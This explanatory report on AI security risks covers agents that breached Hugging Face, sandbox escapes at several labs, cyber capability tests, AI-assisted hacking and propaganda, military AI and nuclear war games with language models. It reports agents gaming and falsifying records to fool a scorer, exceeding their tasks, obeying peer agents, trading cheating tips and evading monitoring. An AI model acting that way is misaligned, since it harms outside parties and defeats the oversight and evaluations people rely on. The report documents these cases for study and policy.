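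*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents came to work together. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages for other agents in a shared internal service. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also released to the public.

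Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs, which might help them learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. Early press reports had said they went there to steal the answers to the test. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

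On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Over the next two days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and collected further credentials. Some took on coordinating roles and assigned work to others. The agents often interfered with one another. On 12 July, a large group of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

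Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's research to help them and were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents' written reasoning contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, which may explain why they accepted such orders so easily.

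Other agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the full report, that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard at falsifying records to fool the scorer.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which wiped the first board, but the people leading that response did not know what the board was or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents set up another board.

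OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running during these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so the result may make the software look more effective than it is.

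Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell from them which model was involved, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, after a security alert about its network, and said so publicly the next day.

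### Disclosures by other companies and testers

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. The piece does not define where an incident begins and ends. US guidance published in October excludes actions that an attacker provoked by planting instructions.

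Anthropic disclosed intrusions at three companies soon after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and Meta disclosed one in early August. Digital Trends' *AI models keep escaping their sandboxes, and Kimi K3 is the latest* covers both disclosures and a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from other systems. In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from these reports.

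| Date in 2026 | System | Outside party | Reported cause | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by early August | Anthropic models | Three companies | Test machines had live internet access after a misunderstanding with a test partner | – |
| 18 July | An Anthropic model | Philadelphia police, who received a fabricated tip | Anthropic mainly blames test software and operational failures for its incidents | Undetected for 72 days |
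| May | Google's Gemini | Three companies | – | About four months |
| Disclosed in early August | Meta AI | One company | The model escaped its sandbox | – |
| Reported on 6 August | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | GitHub, a code-sharing site, with no break-in | A leak in a sandbox from the UK AI Security Institute | – |

In the Anthropic case involving the test partner, the operators had told the models that they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks something it was told is a practice target has not clearly exceeded its instructions, even if the target turns out to be a real company. But the models still caused real damage, as one published a malicious software package that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed.

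The Kimi K3 case is milder because the model did not try to break into anything. During a test of the model's defensive skills by Frontier Security, a US research company, Kimi K3 found a gap in the sandbox, reached the internet and copied answers that were already public on GitHub. *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, told Bloomberg the model lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model". Copying public answers is poor evidence of hacking ability, but the case does show that a model can take advantage of an opening without being told to. Because anyone can download Kimi K3, Moonshot cannot add guardrails to the copies that other people run. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) covers the resulting dispute over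 whether to blame the model's guardrails or the sandbox's configuration.

Much of the information that emerged between October and December concerned earlier events. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians for the breach in October. The official emails that give the detailed timeline became public on 23 November.

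### Operator error or a tendency of the agents

Many cybersecurity specialists see these incidents as failures of ordinary security practice. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this sacrifices some capability and speed. Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic's test machines should not have had live internet access. OpenAI left its monitors off, missed what its own staff had seen in May and restarted tests without understanding the problem.

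Others quoted by Johnson object mainly to predictions of what comes next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to head the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how such a network would work or survive. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the most capable models need machines found almost only in data centres, so they could not copy themselves and run elsewhere. Both objections are reasonable, but neither explains why agents broke into systems outside their tasks.

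The Medicare case is hard to explain by configuration alone. The model needed internet access for its research, and the task had nothing to do with hacking. At Hugging Face, the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many noted in writing that they were going further. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, the agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. An open network connection gives an agent the opportunity to do this, but something in its training has to make it look for such opportunities. One of the outside investigators calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot", writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence.

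However, this tendency depends heavily on circumstances. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents that drove the incident used unusually high reasoning effort. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports Hartman's view that known controls work, but it also means that the rate without those controls was high enough to measure.

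Even a very rare tendency could cause many incidents across the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed. Most would probably be as minor as the Medicare breach, but an affected government can't know in advance which ones will be minor.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Some capable agents will treat other people's security as one more obstacle when they are stuck and have plenty of time, and poor controls let them act on this. Companies can improve network settings and monitoring quickly. But if the agents' training is also part of the cause, closing the known gaps will reduce intrusions without ending them, because more capable agents will find gaps nobody has noticed.

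### What the companies have not had to disclose

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that chose when to publish it and how much to say. According to The Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that it was up to them whether to notify victims, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

One episode became public only because outside researchers found it. They discovered roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had been using the site to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. After Reuters wrote about the episode, OpenAI acknowledged it and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

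On 16 September OpenAI published a reporting framework with six cases. They did not include the Medicare breach, the only one of OpenAI's known intrusions that involved the Australian government, although the company had known about it for at least a month. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track, partly for security reasons.

Victims can provide only some of the information about these incidents. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events but could not identify the source. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion. TechRadar's contributor points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim may have nothing left to examine if a company takes four months to report a breach, as Google did. He puts the true number of incidents at more than 80, based on his own tally.

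Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack had narrow terms. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on site, without pay from OpenAI, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, and their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Answers to those two questions are needed to tell whether the attack resulted from operator error or a tendency of the agents. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders would have to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to answer them.

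The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

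The Australian government has published only the recommendations of its own review, not the findings. The companies' figures also cannot be compared fairly, because OpenAI searched billions of past runs after July and found cases it had missed at the time. A developer that reports no intrusions may have safer agents, or it may not have searched its records.

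## Attackers who use AI for hacking, biological weapons and propaganda

Hackers and propagandists who use AI have the hostile intentions that doctrine expects, unlike AI agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack. Planners still have to judge what these people can do, but nobody can measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities until the model exists, and by then attackers may already be using it.

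### Estimates that go out of date within months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In one series of tests, models have to find and exploit security flaws. AISI scores them with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

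In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a ministry that based its annual plan on the November figure would have had to double its forecast three months later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI does not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

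The February estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest results are less certain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI cannot tell where the model's limit is. AISI also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, while real attackers can use as many as they can afford. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

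### A simulated attack on a company network

Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a real network has to link dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all.

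Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. But the later version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that tests each model only once, at launch, would miss such an improvement.

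The range is easier than a well-run real network. Nobody defends it, a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers made sure there was a route to full control. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner made claims about what Mythos could do against classified systems. The claims remain unconfirmed, and some experts doubted them. AISI's results cannot settle the matter because the range lacks the monitoring and active defence expected on a classified network.

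### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A government can order a company on its territory to monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot control copies of an open-weight model that people in other countries have already downloaded.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models hack about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the most capable closed models before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

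The low and high figures come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on one range, "The Last Ones," than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. This result suggests a gap of more than seven months for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

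AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to maximize their performance. The estimate covers only hacking, so it cannot be applied to biology. It also cannot be used as a forecast, because GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from before the jump of April 2026, and nobody knows how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview.

In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had copied test answers from GitHub, finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The assessment was a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

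| Model and release date | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Closed | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

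An open-weight model thus finished the range less than four months after the first model did. But by average steps, Kimi K3 only matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Kimi K3 was much further behind on a test of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models turned about 20 of these flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them.

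Safeguards did little to slow the open-weight models in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied. The models are also cheap. At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved. An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for DeepSeek's lower success rate.

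Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that seven Chinese AI developers have distilled its Claude models since February 2026. The largest operation, which Anthropic links to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the same week. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved.

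### What hackers have done with AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the operators built a program that divided each attack among several copies of Claude. Each copy received a small job that looked legitimate on its own, such as checking whether a password worked. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

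Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Most of the hacking tools were standard ones that anyone can download.

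Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The unreliability of AI systems is a problem for attackers too, and the operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery. Anthropic bases its estimate of Claude's share on the pace and volume of requests in its own records, which outsiders cannot examine. It also saw only what the group did with Claude.

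A year later, similar methods had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking spy whose methods fit those of a known state-linked group had AI agents check whether security products recognised his malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders usually slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, but this method could, at least in theory, produce new tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

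Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A French-speaking activist working alone against European political organisations broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. He used stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach an AI service, so his traffic looked to the model's maker like that of legitimate customers. Rules about who may buy access to a model do not prevent attacks made with stolen keys.

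These are the most notable cases the company found, not typical ones. None of the hackers used its most capable models or relied on a technique new to defenders. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. At most, the cases show that AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, so that one person can run a campaign that used to need a team. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers no longer differed from low-risk ones in technical skill, but in how well they organised the AI's work.

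### Whether fixing the basics is enough

Attackers can use a software patch to find the flaw it repairs. They compare the old code with the new, write an exploit and use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was shortening the time this takes. They wrote of the coming change, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

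The agencies gave no figures. An Australian government advisory says the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw has fallen from days to hours, but this too is an official judgement rather than a published series of measurements. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That shows how fast an intrusion can go once it has begun, not how soon attackers can exploit a new flaw.

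The agencies' advice was nonetheless conventional. They told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who has access and rehearse for a breach. The Australian advisory, which government bodies there must follow, goes further. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes it as saying they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected. The advisory tells them to start with the existing list of basic measures, some of which Australia's national auditor has criticised agencies for neglecting. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) calls these fundamentals its most effective defence against an expected "vulnerability storm".

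Several specialists whom Johnson interviewed or quoted for CyberScoop share this view. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, takes the recent AI break-ins seriously but complains that people use them to argue that AI will hack everything and therefore control everything. He would rather see businesses and volunteer maintainers of open-source software strengthen their systems. Actual attacks give this position good support. The hackers in Anthropic's report got in through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and deceptive emails, and basic measures exist against all of these.

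The main objection is that attackers now work faster than organisations can install patches. In Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026), Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says that organisations could not keep up with patching before AI and certainly will not now. He wants them to treat a breach as inevitable. His company sells security products, but part of his argument is sound, because a patch cannot stop an attack that happens before it is installed.

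Faster attacks take away much of the protection that frequent patching used to give. Suppose that attackers need five days to exploit a newly published flaw, and that patches appear at random times. An organisation that installs patches once a week is then exposed for about seven hours per flaw on average, and one that installs them once a month for about ten days. If attackers need almost no time, the averages rise to three and a half days and 15 days. The weekly patcher is still better off, but its exposure has grown twelvefold, compared with an increase of less than half for the monthly patcher.

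The Australian authorities seem to accept this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to patch internet-facing services quickly, automatically where a faulty patch would do little harm, and to list those services every day. It asks boards to accept brief outages as a result. Quick patching is easier for a website than for a power station, where engineers may wait months for a chance to update a control system. Patching also cannot help against flaws that only the attacker knows about. In both cases, the basic measures that help are those that limit the damage from an intruder who is already inside, such as dividing up networks and keeping tested backups.

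Safeguards on AI models may also slow defenders. Investigators at Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the July 2026 attack on the company, but the models' safety controls blocked the work because it involved real attack code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) concludes that the rules restrict defenders but not attackers, who use whatever works. He acknowledges that his company, which sells planning software to military commands, has a commercial interest in looser access rules, and that an intruder could steal a defender's access. The episode is also evidence against the claim that agencies can do without advanced AI, although anyone can download the model that helped.

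### Biological weapons

The best experimental evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which gave some of its 153 novices help from mid-2025 AI models. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five.

The trial therefore found no sign that AI turned beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or lowering it.

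Developers rate their newer models as riskier. In June 2026, Anthropic published its safety test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a system card, where it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In its September misuse report, Anthropic says that its 2025 models were far from being able to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research. Their safeguards were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The company has since put stronger restrictions on its latest models and, WDBO reports, blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

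Both findings can be true because they concern different people and different models. A novice may understand every instruction and still fail in the laboratory, where much depends on practice. AISI's tests show a similar gap between knowledge and skill. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions, and frontier models have scored far higher. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher. Some models from 2025 that answered long written questions well were still far worse than experts at finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. A well-resourced team already has people with practical skills, so it may instead need expert advice, which models are better at giving.

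The trial measured what people did, but it used models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's rating covers a recent model, but it is the company's judgement from tests and does not show that anyone could build a weapon. If a health ministry waits for a trial of each new model, its results will always be for an older one.

### Propaganda

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more telling because people often express agreement in a survey without acting on it.

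Such an experiment shows that AI can persuade people who pay attention to its message, but it gives little evidence of how many voters would pay attention during an election. People in a study have agreed to take part, while a propagandist first has to get voters to notice the message. Voters also hear from the other side, friends and the news, often for months, and many made up their minds long ago. A change of opinion measured in a study may have faded by polling day.

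Documented propaganda operations suggest that finding an audience is harder than producing content. Anthropic describes nine that used Claude and rates their reach from one (content stays within a single community on one platform) to six. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them, but few real people responded, and Anthropic rated the operation a two. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines for livestreams aimed at rural viewers. Anthropic found no evidence that the headlines spread beyond the channels that carried them.

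The operations that reached more people did so through radio and television outlets they already had access to. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material that a local radio station broadcast daily, and Anthropic rated that operation a four. Employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to prepare articles and broadcast scripts. AI made the work cheaper in both cases.

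Anthropic sees an operation while its operators are writing the material, but can follow it only through public sources after that. It also stopped several operations early, so their small audiences do not show how many people they might have reached. Operations that use open-weight models may leave no records with any company. Most of the nine cases involved articles and posts rather than personal conversations, which are closer to what canvassers do. In one case, however, operators copied a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. An operation like that can do serious harm by deceiving only a few people, so audience figures are a poor guide to the danger.

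Several campaigns were timed to elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote in September 2025, a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik used Claude to help spread false claims about the country's president. One post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views, although other pro-Russian outlets repeated versions of the story. A Turkish company built a system to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, with about a thousand fake accounts that could supply artificial views on request. High view counts may therefore come from the operation's own accounts, and even real views do not show that anyone voted differently. To find out whether the material changed votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Because ballots are secret, they would have to rely on both groups to report how they voted.

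## AI in military decisions and nuclear command

Armed forces increasingly use AI to sort sensor data, suggest targets and compare plans. Military doctrine commonly assumes that a state's weapons do what their operators order and that people have time to decide. AI makes both assumptions less certain. Even if a person still gives every order, AI can affect what that person knows and how long they have to think.

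### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a drone films a vehicle under a camouflage net, and an image model labels the vehicle a missile launcher. Another program combines the label with intercepted radio traffic and puts the vehicle near the top of a target list. A language model summarises the list, and a commander who has seen only a line of text about the vehicle approves a strike.

An AI system may mislabel a scene that looks unlike anything in its training data. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in its training results showed this. Such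 surprises are more likely in war because conditions change quickly.

An image model's confidence score does not reliably warn that the model has misidentified an unfamiliar object. The model typically divides 100% among the labels it was trained to use. If those are "launcher", "tank" and "lorry", it has to give a combine harvester one of them, and it may assign 94% to "launcher". The score reflects how the object compares with the training examples, so it can be most misleading when the object resembles none of them.

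An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Decoys have always fooled human observers, but a paint pattern that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy. An enemy can also target the text and recordings that analysts rely on. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* of faked audio or video of political and military leaders during a crisis.

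Commanders are supposed to catch the machines' errors, but people tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure, which researchers call automation bias. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that a commander gradually becomes a supervisor as AI takes over filtering and ranking information. Even a sceptical commander can question only the options on the screen. If the same systems then assess the damage after a strike, they may record a mistaken target as a success. The essay does not measure how often this happens.

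### Failures in service

The best-documented failures involve conventional software. On 25 February 1991, a US Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software counted time in tenths of a second, and because one tenth has no exact binary form, the clock drifted with every tick. After about 100 hours of continuous running, it was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery searched the wrong part of the sky.

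Engineers could trace that fault to a particular calculation and correct it, and the new software reached Dhahran the next day. CNAS says decades of investment in testing have worked reasonably well for this kind of software. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's faults to a line of code in the same way.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it. Automation bias was therefore a problem in air defence long before armies adopted machine learning.

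Evidence about newer systems is weaker, because armies keep the records secret. In April 2024, the magazine +972 cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, about 10% of the identifications were wrong, yet some of them spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. If both numbers are right, up to 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

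Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, or similar ones about strikes in 2025 and 2026, from the damage alone, because a bombed house looks the same whether the mistake came from a model, an outdated map or an officer. Investigators would need the system's logs and a record of what the operator saw and how long the operator took to decide. Until someone examines these records, both the claim that AI caused a particular strike and an army's claim that a person made the real decision remain unproven.

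### How two automated defences could escalate

The danger grows when two states' systems react to each other. For example, one country's air-defence software might detect unusual flights near the border and switch on more radars. The neighbour's software might classify the radars as preparation for an attack and disperse missile launchers. The first country's software would then detect the launchers and recommend a higher alert. Both systems would be working as designed, but neither government could tell whether the other had ordered its last move or a program had made it automatically.

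If each side answers with a move 20% stronger than the last, the response after ten moves is about six times as strong as the first. Officials who take an hour over each move have ten hours to telephone one another, while software that takes ten seconds per move finishes the exchange in less than two minutes. That speed removes the time in which people could clear up the misunderstanding behind the exchange, though it does not cause the misunderstanding.

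On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive a leading US share index down by about 9% during the day, and most of the loss disappeared within about half an hour. The recovery began after an exchange's safety mechanism paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. Two hostile states have no shared exchange that can pause both their forces, and a missile fired by mistake cannot be cancelled the way a trade can.

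No one has publicly documented an exchange like this between two countries' military AI systems, but fear of one could already do harm. Shanahan points out that a state could destabilise a crisis merely by appearing to reduce human oversight of its nuclear weapons, because its rivals would prepare for faster and less predictable reactions.

### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises by having them play the leaders. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models run invented countries. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 and are now long out of date, could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model wrote the consequences. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, although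 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common and that nuclear strikes were rare outliers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 longer games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

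Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could lie. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had a deadline. The game also simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental.

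In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models differed in how far they escalated. The table gives shares of each model's 14 appearances, where a game between a model and itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
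| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, by accident) |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was 0% without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious.

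Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and an opponent could mistake them for deliberate moves. The models sometimes tried to exploit them. In one case, Claude reasoned that its opponent might see its accident as part of a deliberate strategy, which would give Claude cover for a real nuclear threat.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that luck may explain why GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war and Claude did not. This objection is fair for the last column of the table, since Claude made strategic threats more often and could have had the same bad luck. It affects the finding on tactical weapons much less, because the models mostly chose to use those themselves.

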